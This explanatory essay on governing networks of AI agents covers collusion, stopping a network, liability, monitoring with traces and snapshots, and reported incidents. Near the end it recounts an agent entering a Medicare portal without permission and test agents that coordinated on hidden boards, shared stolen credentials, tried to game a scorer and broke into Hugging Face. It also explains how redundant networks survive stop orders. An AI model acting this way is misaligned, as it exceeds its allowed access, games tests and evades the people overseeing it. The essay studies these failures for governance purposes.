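| Conflict | Agents have different goals and fail to cooperate | Two clinics' agents repeatedly cancel each other's bookings for the last appointment |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Two clinics' agents keep the price of a consultation high |

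(The examples are invented.)

The middle row matters most for owners with different aims. Hammond and colleagues point out that even agents faithful to the people they serve can conflict if those people's interests diverge. Both clinics' agents may be doing what their owners asked. Training either agent better wouldn't create a second appointment, so the owners need a rule for sharing the one they have.

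Collusion is another problem for the idea of one mind with many owners, because the sites in such a mind must exchange partial results and adjust to one another, as agents that fix prices do. The messages alone might look like ordinary cooperation, so a monitor would have to know who gains and who loses from the exchange. Hammond and colleagues also list steganography, which hides messages inside innocent-looking ones, as a form collusion might take.

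"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" identifies seven factors that make failures more likely. They include destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops, chaos and phase transitions, and private information, which causes the trouble with W-values. The list describes what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. The report, published in early 2025, describes groups of advanced agents as still rare and often tightly controlled. It also criticises developers for testing AI systems in isolation when the systems would soon be dealing with one another.

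### Moltbook

A year later, Moltbook brought together agents belonging to many different people. This Reddit-style forum opened on 28 January 2026, and only AI agents could take part, though people could watch. The agents posted, commented and voted in thousands of topic groups. They discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Some observers took this as a sign that machines were forming a society on their own.

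*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected when the forum claimed 1.5 million agents. About 17,000 human accounts were behind those agents, an average of 88 agents each. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could also use the exposed system to post as any agent. These findings qualify the account in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which counts over two million registered agents and describes the forum as having no human users in the interaction loop.

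Li then tried to measure how much of the activity was directed by people. Most of the agents used software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. An agent acting without human prompting should therefore post fairly regularly, and a person who tells it to post immediately will make the gaps between posts less regular. Li measured this regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3.

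In two weeks, 55,932 agents posted or commented, and 9,838 of them had the five posts the method requires. Li classified 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (above 1.0). The other 29.9 per cent were unclear.

After the security breach, Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This fits Li's interpretation, since people who were directing their agents would notice the interruption sooner. But the difference mainly shows that agents with irregular timing had attentive owners, who may not have written or ordered each post.

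Other checks gave less support. Li expected promotional content and details of the owners' accounts to be related to timing, but found no significant relation. He concludes that the three measures capture different kinds of human influence. The results could equally mean that timing is a poor guide to human influence. An agent that wakes every four hours but often decides not to post will look irregular, while a person can write an agent's opinions in advance and let it post them on schedule. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) takes the more cautious view that public traces alone can't show how much of the agents' behavior is autonomous and how much is prompted by humans. Li's percentages are best read as a rough estimate for the most active sixth of the agents.

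His evidence on the most famous episodes is stronger, because it doesn't depend on exact percentages. He traced six viral phenomena to the agents that started them and found none that clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four accounts produced about 32 per cent of all comments, often within a second of one another, until the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5 per cent. The number of comments was therefore a very poor measure of agreement among independent agents.

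The agents showed little sign of solving problems together. In Li's data, 93.8 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, so there were few conversations in which one agent could build on another's answer. When one agent commented on another's post, the second almost never reciprocated. Li also cites an analysis by Lin and colleagues in which over 93 per cent of comments received no reply and about a third of all messages were copies of popular templates.

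The agents on Moltbook did influence each other. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of each topic group and enforced those norms on others. So reputation can change what agents do, even when they have many different owners. But Moltbook's rewards were votes and "karma" points, which measure popularity. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of the upvotes. Correcting an error deep in somebody else's discussion was therefore unlikely to earn an agent many votes.

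*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether agents on the forum thinly imitated human behaviour or had a very different kind of social behaviour. For joint reasoning, imitation seems the better description. But Moltbook was a weak test of what such agents could achieve. Nobody gave them a common problem with a known answer, or compared the group's result with that of its best member, as O'Leary and Humphrys did with their ten minds. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the forum was a side activity for agents that worked as personal assistants and programming tools.

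Moltbook also had many owners only in a limited sense, because thousands of people owned the agents but the agents' posts, votes and reputations were all on one site. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta acquired the site in March 2026.

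## Stopping the system and answering for it

Moltbook's owner can switch off the whole forum, but no single owner can switch off a network of independent sites. Goertzel's design assumed that nobody controls the Web, and most global-brain researchers saw this as an advantage. Some of them also worried that nobody could correct the network if it turned out badly.

### The dispute over sanity and freedom

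On the Global Brain Group's mailing list, Russell asked whether a global brain would be sane. He thought one was clearly forming. He compared human society to a cancer, whose cells thrive at the body's expense until the body dies, and he feared that self-centred, materialistic people would pass this fault on to the network, so he wanted them to change inwardly first.

Turchin largely agreed. The best outcome he could foresee was a calamity severe enough to force drastic changes but mild enough for humanity to survive. Gregory Stock, a biologist whose book *Metaman* also describes society as a superorganism, thought selfishness was natural and that modern society had succeeded despite it.

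Mayer-Kress thought Russell's fear contradicted itself. Once the links between members are strong enough, he argued, each member gains more by supporting the whole than by exploiting it, and the network can detect and suppress violations of its rules. A country that now saves money by polluting would find it cheaper to stop. This is the most useful of the replies because it describes a mechanism, but strong links alone don't produce it. Gnutella's users were well connected, yet most of them shared nothing. Someone has to write the rules, detect violations and be able to punish them, and Mayer-Kress didn't say who would do this.

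Goertzel gave sanity a more technical meaning, which was whether the parts of the network would understand each other. By this standard, a network is slightly less sane if a clinic and a university in it mean different things by "urgent". He considered this an engineering problem that people and AI agents could fix while the network was running, though he feared that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest. His definition leaves out harm to outsiders, since two clinics' agents may understand each other perfectly while fixing prices.

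Paulo Garrido, writing on a related mailing list, was more worried about freedom. He saw society as a tool for increasing the power and freedom of individuals. He thought that if society became an organism with its own brain, it would have to restrict its members, and that people should then kill it.

Heylighen (2002), in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, answers this kind of objection by comparing the network's rules to a traffic code. Requiring everyone to drive on the same side of the road makes people freer to travel, because the roads would otherwise be dangerous and blocked. He adds that the network needs independent members, because if they all made the same choices, the group would be no cleverer than one person. He also argues that the global brain could not escape human control, since it would stop existing if people stopped using it.

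That last argument is weak. If the dog owner leaves, the network carries on without her, and she loses its services. Leaving would stop the network only if nearly everybody did it. The argument was more plausible in 2002, when most programs ran only when a person used them. An agent that runs every four hours and calls other agents can keep a network active while its owner is asleep.

### What each lever can reach

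Control over such a network can mean steering it, limiting it, stopping it or undoing what it has done. Someone who can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

Steering changes what sites tend to do without forbidding anything. Heylighen imagines a transport network where the price of a polluting route rises as sensors register more pollution. Travellers' programs take the new price into account, so nobody has to order vehicles off the road. Goertzel thought the early stages of a Web mind were extremely important, so anyone who wanted to influence its development had to understand it before it was fully formed.

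Limits, such as the proportional cap on activation or a permission that covers only one video, must be set before anything goes wrong. When people ask who controls a system, they usually mean who can stop it. The table lists the main ways to stop a system.

| Lever | Who holds it | How far it reaches | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's switch | The site's owner | All machines in one administrative domain | Other sites, and requests already sent to them |
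| Revoked credentials | Whoever issued them | Every site that checks whether they are still valid | Access that needs no credentials, and sites that don't check |
| Removal from a registry | The registry's operator | Programs that look for the site there | Programs that already have the address, and entries in other registries |
| Withdrawn hosting | The hosting company | Whatever the site runs on that company's machines | Copies elsewhere, which the owner can put back online |
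| Network blocking | A network operator, sometimes on a government's orders | Traffic that crosses that network | The site itself, and traffic that takes another route |
| Court order | A court | People and companies that the court can compel | Owners abroad, and owners whom nobody can identify |

The owner's switch is the most certain of these but stops the fewest sites. A hosting company can stop many more. Three public music databases closed together when they lost the same host, and Cloudflare's network hosted most of the working MCP servers in the small sample described earlier. Pressure on a few hosting companies might therefore be the quickest way to stop a large part of today's agent network, but it would also cut off many owners who had done nothing wrong.

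Stopping the system may require several measures at once. A court could order the clinic to stop its agent, but if the university is in another country, somebody has to ask a court there too. In the meantime, the clinic can revoke the university's access to its records, although this won't retrieve any records the university has already copied.

### Why a stop order can miss

Suppose a fault makes agents send each other pointless tasks, and each task leads to three more at sites chosen at random. If a stop order reaches 60 per cent of the sites, each task still leads to an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 more, so the work keeps growing. If the order reaches 70 per cent, the average falls to 0.9 and the work eventually dies out, but each remaining task first leads to a total of about ten, counting itself.

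In general, if each task leads to z more, the order has to reach a share of the sites greater than

1 − 1/z.

This is two-thirds if z is 3 and nine-tenths if z is 10. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the same formula gives the share of people who need to be immune.

The calculation assumes that a task sent to a stopped site is lost. But a well-designed agent looks for a replacement, just as Petals finds another server with the same layers. Features like this, which help a network survive broken sites, also help it survive attempts to stop it. If every failed request moves to a working site, each task still leads to three more, and an order that reaches 90 per cent of the sites only shifts the work to the remaining 10 per cent until they run out of capacity.

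Queued tasks can also run after someone cancels the original request. Suppose the dog owner cancels her request at noon. By then, the clinic's agent has passed a task to the university's agent, which has sent a video to the analysis company. The clinic's agent can cancel the task it gave the university's agent, but the university's agent then has to cancel the one it gave the analysis company. If the university's server is down at noon, it may miss the cancellation, resume the task at one o'clock and book the specialist anyway. Restoring a backup a week later could bring back the whole list of unfinished tasks.

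Whoever sent the stop order may not know about any of this, because a silent site may have obeyed the order or ignored it.

Permissions that expire are more dependable. If the university's agent must renew its permission with the clinic every ten minutes, the clinic can stop it by refusing to renew, and the permission runs out even if the university never receives a message. The proportional cap has a similar advantage, because activity dies away once the input ends. However, when permissions are short, a brief fault at the clinic also stops legitimate work. Short permissions also have no effect on tasks that don't need the clinic's permission.

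Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do damage. An agent that is moving an appointment may have cancelled the old one and not yet booked the new one. An agent needs a safe point to stop at and a way to resume if the order to stop was a mistake.

Undoing the system's actions is even harder than stopping it. The clinic can refund a payment, and sites can subtract a false contribution from a relevance score if they have kept it separate. But once a stranger has read a medical record, the disclosure can't be undone. Even reversible actions are hard to reverse if nobody knows which sites acted on the original request, and that depends on what can be proved from their logs.

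### A market with built-in brakes

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a way to build many of these controls into a network from the start. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform, might first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents, none of which has this ability alone. For instance, one agent could divide up the work on a financial report and combine the results, while others find company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trends.

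This is close to Goertzel's distinction between clever parts and clever organisation, but Tomašev and colleagues treat the possibility as a danger to prepare for. They fear that nobody would notice such a system forming, and that a better program for sharing out tasks could suddenly produce one.

The plan has four layers: rules for a market where agents trade services, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. No layer has to be perfect, as long as the layers tend to fail for different reasons.

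The market would have several ways to stop or restrain agents:

- *Identity.* Every agent has an identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The same applies to agents that other agents help to create.
- *Deposits.* An agent puts up money before it takes on a high-risk task, and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
- *Circuit breakers.* If activity rises too fast, the market first raises charges or limits requests for the agents concerned. At the extreme, it pauses everything non-essential until somebody has worked out what happened.
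- *Barriers.* Agents that run code, for example, can't directly call agents that hold data. They have to go through a slower, monitored gateway.

Agents might learn to stay just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues want some of the thresholds to be secret and changeable. They also want to use market prices to steer agents. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95 per cent of the text repeated existing entries, and a low fee if the text was new and verifiable.

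The plan also deals with the dog owner's cancelled request. Whoever stops an agent would need a reliable record of every task it had passed to others, so that those tasks could be stopped too, and a safe way to restart them. This is one of the best parts of the proposal, and it would be useful even if patchwork AGI never appeared.

All this depends on owners joining the market. Tomašev and colleagues want to separate the market from the open Internet by monitored gates. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such an environment a sandbox, and distinguishes sandboxes by how they arise and how easily things pass in and out. Its default scenario is an economy with open boundaries that nobody designed, which is much more like the Web than a gated market is.

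Suppose the clinic joins the market and the university stays outside. The market's operator can pause the clinic's agent or take its deposit, but it holds no deposit from the university and cannot pause the university's agent. It can close the gate between them, which protects the clinic but still lets the university's agent deal with everyone else outside the market.

Owners might join voluntarily if enough customers insisted on it. In a hypothetical example, an agent has 1,000 potential customers and earns £2 from each, or £1.50 after the cost of the market's safety checks. As a member, it can serve all of them and earn £1,500. If it stays out, it loses every customer who deals only with members, so joining is more profitable once more than 250 customers insist on membership.

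The example leaves out competition, which could force members to lower their prices until the checks were no longer worth paying for. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents. The extra income might persuade the pharmacy or the pet shop to pay for checks, but it won't persuade someone who runs an agent for fraud, and a hobbyist who earns nothing from an agent has little reason to do so.

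They also suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch what passes between the agents instead of having to interpret one system's internal reasoning. This is plausible for a market that records every transaction, but on the open Web the clinic and the university exchange messages privately, and A2A lets each agent keep its plans private.

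The market would also need a central authority to check identities, hold deposits and order pauses. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture this authority and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. The plan makes the network controllable partly by giving up the independence of its sites. It is untested, and many of its measures still need development.

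### Harm by many hands

Stopping a network doesn't settle who should answer for harm it has already done. When many people or programs contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Tomašev and colleagues mention this "problem of many hands" as a difficulty for large groups of agents.

An invented case shows how it could arise. The dog is allergic to a common sedative, and the clinic's records say so. Three sites handle the owner's request:

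1. The clinic's rule is to share only what a task requires. It has asked the university for an opinion on the licking, so its agent sends the behaviour notes and leaves out the allergy.
2. The university's rule is to choose the standard treatment unless the notes give a reason not to. Its agent, which a university vet has authorised to act in routine cases, prescribes the sedative.
3. The online pharmacy's rule is to check that the prescriber is registered and that the dose suits the dog's weight. Both are in order, so its agent sends the tablets.

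The dog has a severe reaction. The harm would not have happened without all three sites, though each acted within its rules. The narrow permission that protected the owner's privacy also helped hide the allergy.

Two common tests of responsibility lead to opposite conclusions. All three sites are responsible if the test is whether the harm would have happened without a site's contribution, but none is if the test is whether that contribution alone was enough to cause the harm. Dividing the blame equally would be simple but would ignore what each site knew and could have done.

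Some legal scholars and economists ask who could have prevented the harm with the least expense or effort. The university deserves most of the blame, because its agent made the missing information dangerous by prescribing a sedative without asking about allergies. That was careless, even if the university's rules allowed it. The clinic could have prevented the harm by adding one line about the allergy, but it had asked for an opinion and didn't know that the agent would prescribe anything.

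An owner can follow its own rules and still fail to take reasonable care, so many cases of this kind are less puzzling than they look. The hardest cases are those where every rule is reasonable. In the runaway loop between the clinic and the university, for example, neither owner could detect the loop from its own settings. If the loop put a dangerous page at the top of the search results, it would be hard to call either owner careless.

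Tomašev and colleagues see a precedent in corporate law, which can hold a company liable as a single body for what its employees do together. The comparison has limited use here because the clinic, the university and the pharmacy never formed a company, so their combination has no directors, bank account or insurer. The insurance that Tomašev and colleagues also propose would be more practical, because a common fund could pay the dog owner before anyone settled how to divide the blame.

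Another solution would be to make the first site liable for the whole chain, as a building contractor is for subcontractors. The clinic would compensate the owner and then recover what it could from the university and the pharmacy. The owner would deal with only one party, and the clinic would have a strong reason to choose its partners carefully. It would probably then refuse to work with any site that had no contract or insurance, which would close the network to most unfamiliar sites.

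### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides most responsibilities between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If the university builds an agent and the clinic uses it on its clients, the university is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

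The Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that a person can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

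The sedative case would probably fall outside these duties, because advice on pets isn't among the high-risk uses. Even for a high-risk use, the Act would fit a spontaneous network poorly. Each owner might be the provider of its own agent, but nobody supplies the whole network under their own name. A stop button on one agent also wouldn't stop tasks the agent has already passed to other sites.

The EU's new product liability directive may help victims more. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The dog owner wouldn't have to prove that anybody was careless, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If several companies were liable for the same damage, she could claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to split the bill.

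This would solve much of the problem of many hands for her if she could find a defective product. The tablets were not defective. The university's agent is the best candidate, but the university could argue that it provided veterinary advice, which is a service and not a product. The runaway loop may involve no defective product, since each program works properly until it interacts with the other.

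### The Medicare portal

In 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government website without permission, and the government learned of it only months later. The agent first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The table uses the article's dates, in Australian time, except for the last, which comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

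| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a security weakness | 88 |
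| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It took about four more weeks to email the agency, using an address meant for tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but criticised the delay and promised to examine why the government's systems had missed the access.

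This should have been an easy case because it involved one company's agent and one agency's portal, with no chain of independent sites between them. The agency could have shut the portal at any time but didn't know that it needed to. OpenAI could have stopped the agent and had records of its actions, but its staff didn't recognise the problem until 54 days later.

Australian law did not settle who should answer for it either. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that reporting such incidents was up to them and that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Several Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution, but the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after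 OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Offences of unauthorised access typically require a person who meant to get in and knew it was forbidden, which is difficult to prove against a company whose staff found out about the access from old records.

On 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation, as quoted by the blog Bot Mutiny in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit.

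The government also plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It intends to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, so none of this was law in December 2026.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age, it would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anyone at the company intended the conduct, so the offence would suit the Medicare case well.

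It would suit the sedative case badly. The university may have built its agent on a model from a company that didn't know about the clinic or the pharmacy, and the model may have worked as intended. The fault was in what information the three owners had arranged to share with each other. A reporting duty that covered only AI companies would also miss this fault, because the dog owner would probably complain to the pharmacy, and only the clinic's records would show that the dog was allergic.

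## Monitoring a system that no one sees whole

In the sedative case, the clinic's records would show the allergy, the university's the prescription and the pharmacy's the order. Each owner could truthfully report that its own agent had followed the rules, so finding the cause would require records from all three sites.

### What each position shows

| Position | What it shows | What stays hidden |
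|---|---|---|
| A site's owner | The actions of its own programs, and the messages they sent and received | What other sites did before and afterwards |
| A registry's operator | Descriptions of sites, and who looked them up | Whether anyone then called the site |
| A network operator | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | The content of encrypted messages |
| A model provider | The text its model received and produced for every customer | Models that owners run on their own machines |
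| An outside researcher | Public posts and descriptions, and which addresses respond | Private messages and logs |

The model provider often sees the most content. If the clinic's agent and the university's agent use the same company's model, that company handles text from both, although its contracts may forbid it from keeping or combining the text. Outside researchers see the least. Moltbook was unusual because anyone could read its posts and comments, but even there researchers couldn't tell how many of the posts were written by people.

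*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents are in some ways easier to monitor than human agents, because designers can make them record their activities automatically and in detail. But AI agents act too fast and in too many places for traditional monitoring, and an agent's written reasoning may not match how it works.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses three ways to make agents easier to follow: identifiers, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It considers how these would work when one company runs the agents and when many parties do, and what role hardware and software suppliers could play. Logs are the hardest of the three to use across many owners, because each owner's logs are of limited use until someone can match them with the others.

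### Joining the logs with a trace

A *trace* is a record that links the messages and actions caused by one original request. When the dog owner sends her question, the clinic's server gives it a unique number, say 7F3. Every message that results from her question carries 7F3 along with its own number and the number of the message that caused it.

| Whose log | Trace | Message | Caused by | Event |
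|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 7F3 | 1 | – | The owner asks about the licking |
| Clinic | 7F3 | 2 | 1 | The behaviour notes go to the university |
| University | 7F3 | 3 | 2 | The prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Pharmacy | 7F3 | 4 | 3 | The tablets go to the owner |

Anyone with the three logs can now put the events in order, even if the sites' clocks differ. An investigator can use the trace to find which records to open, although it doesn't explain the harm because it contains nothing about an allergy. The clinic could also use it to find where to send a cancellation.

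The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard, Trace Context, for passing such numbers along with Web requests, but it can't make a site's owner keep the numbers or show them to anyone. If the university replaces 7F3 with its own number and keeps no record of the change, the trace breaks in two. A dishonest site could also attach 7F3 to unrelated work, making it look as if the clinic had started it.

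Traces work better when sites trade services than when they reason together. A purchase usually has one cause, but a page's activation is the sum of contributions from many messages. If the sites form a loop, after a few rounds almost every message is a partial cause of almost every other. A trace of Goertzel's MindSites would show which sites took part in an answer, but not how much each one contributed.

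### A snapshot of three sites

A trace follows one request, but some questions are about the whole network at one time, such as whether all work has finished or whether every site is waiting for another. Sites without a common clock can't all record their state at the same instant.

For example, suppose the clinic, the university and the video-analysis company trade in credits. There are 100 in all, and no site can create more. The clinic has 60, the university 25 and the video company 10, and the other 5 are on their way from the university to the clinic. A monitor reads the clinic's balance as 60. The clinic then sends 20 credits to the university, and the monitor reads the university's balance after they arrive, so it counts those 20 credits twice.

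In 1985, Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, solved this problem with a *marker*, a special message that separates what a site sent before it recorded its state from what it sent later. Here is how the method works if the clinic and the video company are each connected only to the university:

1. The clinic records its balance of 60 and sends a marker to the university. It starts to note whatever arrives from the university.
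2. The 5 credits arrive, and the clinic notes them as having been in transit.
3. The clinic sends the university 20 credits, which travel behind the marker.
4. The marker reaches the university. The university records its balance of 25, sends markers to the clinic and the video company, and starts to note what arrives from the video company. The 20 credits arrive too late to be in its recorded balance.
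5. The video company, which has not yet received its marker, sends the university 4 credits. The university notes them as having been in transit.
6. The university's markers arrive. The clinic stops taking notes. The video company records its balance, now 6, and sends a marker back, at which point the university stops too.

The recorded balances and the credits in transit add up to 60 + 25 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 100. The sites kept working throughout, and nothing was missed or counted twice.

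This combined state never existed, because the 5 credits had already arrived when the 4 left. It can still be used to detect what Chandy and Lamport call a stable property, one that stays true once it becomes true, such as the computation having ended or the sites being deadlocked. Two snapshots would both miss a burst of activity that starts and ends between them.

The method assumes that messages arrive without errors and in the order a site sent them, but separate Web requests can arrive out of order. If the 20 credits reached the university before the marker did, the university would record a balance of 45, and the total would come to 120.

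Every site also has to cooperate. If the university ignores the marker, the clinic waits forever for one in return and the video company never learns that a snapshot has started. If the university reports 15 credits instead of 25, the total of 90 reveals a problem but not which site caused it. Relevance scores don't have a fixed total, so a false score might go unnoticed. Snapshots would therefore work best in something like the gated market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, whose operator could require members to take part.

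### When only some sites report

Site owners on the open Web can withhold their logs, so an investigator will usually have only some of them. Suppose a request passes through six sites in five messages. The sender and receiver both log each message, so the investigator can recover it if either one shares its log. The whole chain is recoverable unless two neighbouring sites both withhold their logs.

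If each site reports with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of recovering a whole chain of n sites is

Rₙ = pRₙ₋₁ + (1 − p)pRₙ₋₂, where R₀ = R₁ = 1.

The first term covers the cases in which the last site reports. The second covers the cases in which the last site is silent, so the site before it has to report.

| Share of sites that report | Chance of recovering one message | Chance of recovering the whole chain | Chance that all six sites report |
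|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 9% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 91% | 67% | 12% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 53% |

With 30 per cent of sites reporting, the investigator sees about half of all messages but can rarely follow a request from beginning to end. Checking both sides' accounts of every message, which matters if sites may lie, requires reports from all six sites. The last column shows that this is possible only about half the time, even when 90 per cent of sites report.

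Real sites would not decide independently whether to report. If all six used one hosting company that kept logs for its customers, they would report or stay silent together. With a 30 per cent chance that the company reports, the chance of recovering the chain would also be 30 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if the sites decided independently. But someone who wants to hide a chain can pass it through two silent sites of their own in a row, which prevents its recovery however many other sites report.

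### Warning signs

A monitor can also look for patterns in the traffic without reconstructing any single request. Each of these patterns has innocent causes too.

| Sign | What it may mean | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each message causes more than one other on average | Pointless work is multiplying | One request compares prices at 200 shops |
| The loop gain approaches or passes 1 | Sites keep each other active | Two agents revise a joint report many times |
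| Traffic concentrates on a few sites | One site directs the others, or many sites attack one | A public database becomes popular |
| Many new links appear suddenly | Agents have found a new channel or target | A directory adds a group of new sites |

A monitor can tell some false alarms from real ones by waiting. The price comparison causes 200 messages and then ends, whereas pointless work keeps growing from one round to the next. But that work can grow quickly while the monitor waits to be sure. If each message causes three more, the fifth round alone contains 243 messages.

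Missing reports also distort the signs. Suppose 30 per cent of sites report and a monitor has found one message. It has a 71 per cent chance of seeing any given message caused by that one. If each message causes an average of 1.3 others, the monitor will count about 0.93 and conclude that the activity is dying out when it is growing. The monitor can correct for this if it knows what share of sites report, but on an open network it probably doesn't.

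### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to find a working attack on a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

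The agents found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, examine what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

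At first the agents mostly asked questions and asked for help. Later they shared ways to cheat on the test, software tools, stolen login details and assignments. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator.

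They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some results together that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. This is much stronger evidence of joint problem-solving than anything on Moltbook. But the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

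### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted its security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the attack. OpenAI had seen its agents' message boards weeks earlier. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the Internet without permission |
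| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a message board, and they decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the software store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume, and agents start a new board the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
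| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the incidents |

It took nine days from the start of the break-in, and 55 days from when OpenAI first saw a message board, to find out whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised alarms in time, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

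The two companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the login details had already been cancelled after their use in the attack, and dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

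These details served as a trace because each was an identifier that appeared in both companies' records. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records alone. An attacker who used different login details and storage for each step would leave far fewer shared identifiers.

### What the records allowed

Hugging Face was able to reconstruct what the attacker had done. In a later technical timeline, it counted about 17,600 recovered actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Its staff used AI agents to read the logs and reported that this took hours instead of days.

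They had first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Running it there also kept the stolen login details from leaving the company.

Wijk and colleagues had much better material, because they could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's run, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The gaps came partly from resets that erased an agent's recent history. The transcripts also lacked times for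 individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them.

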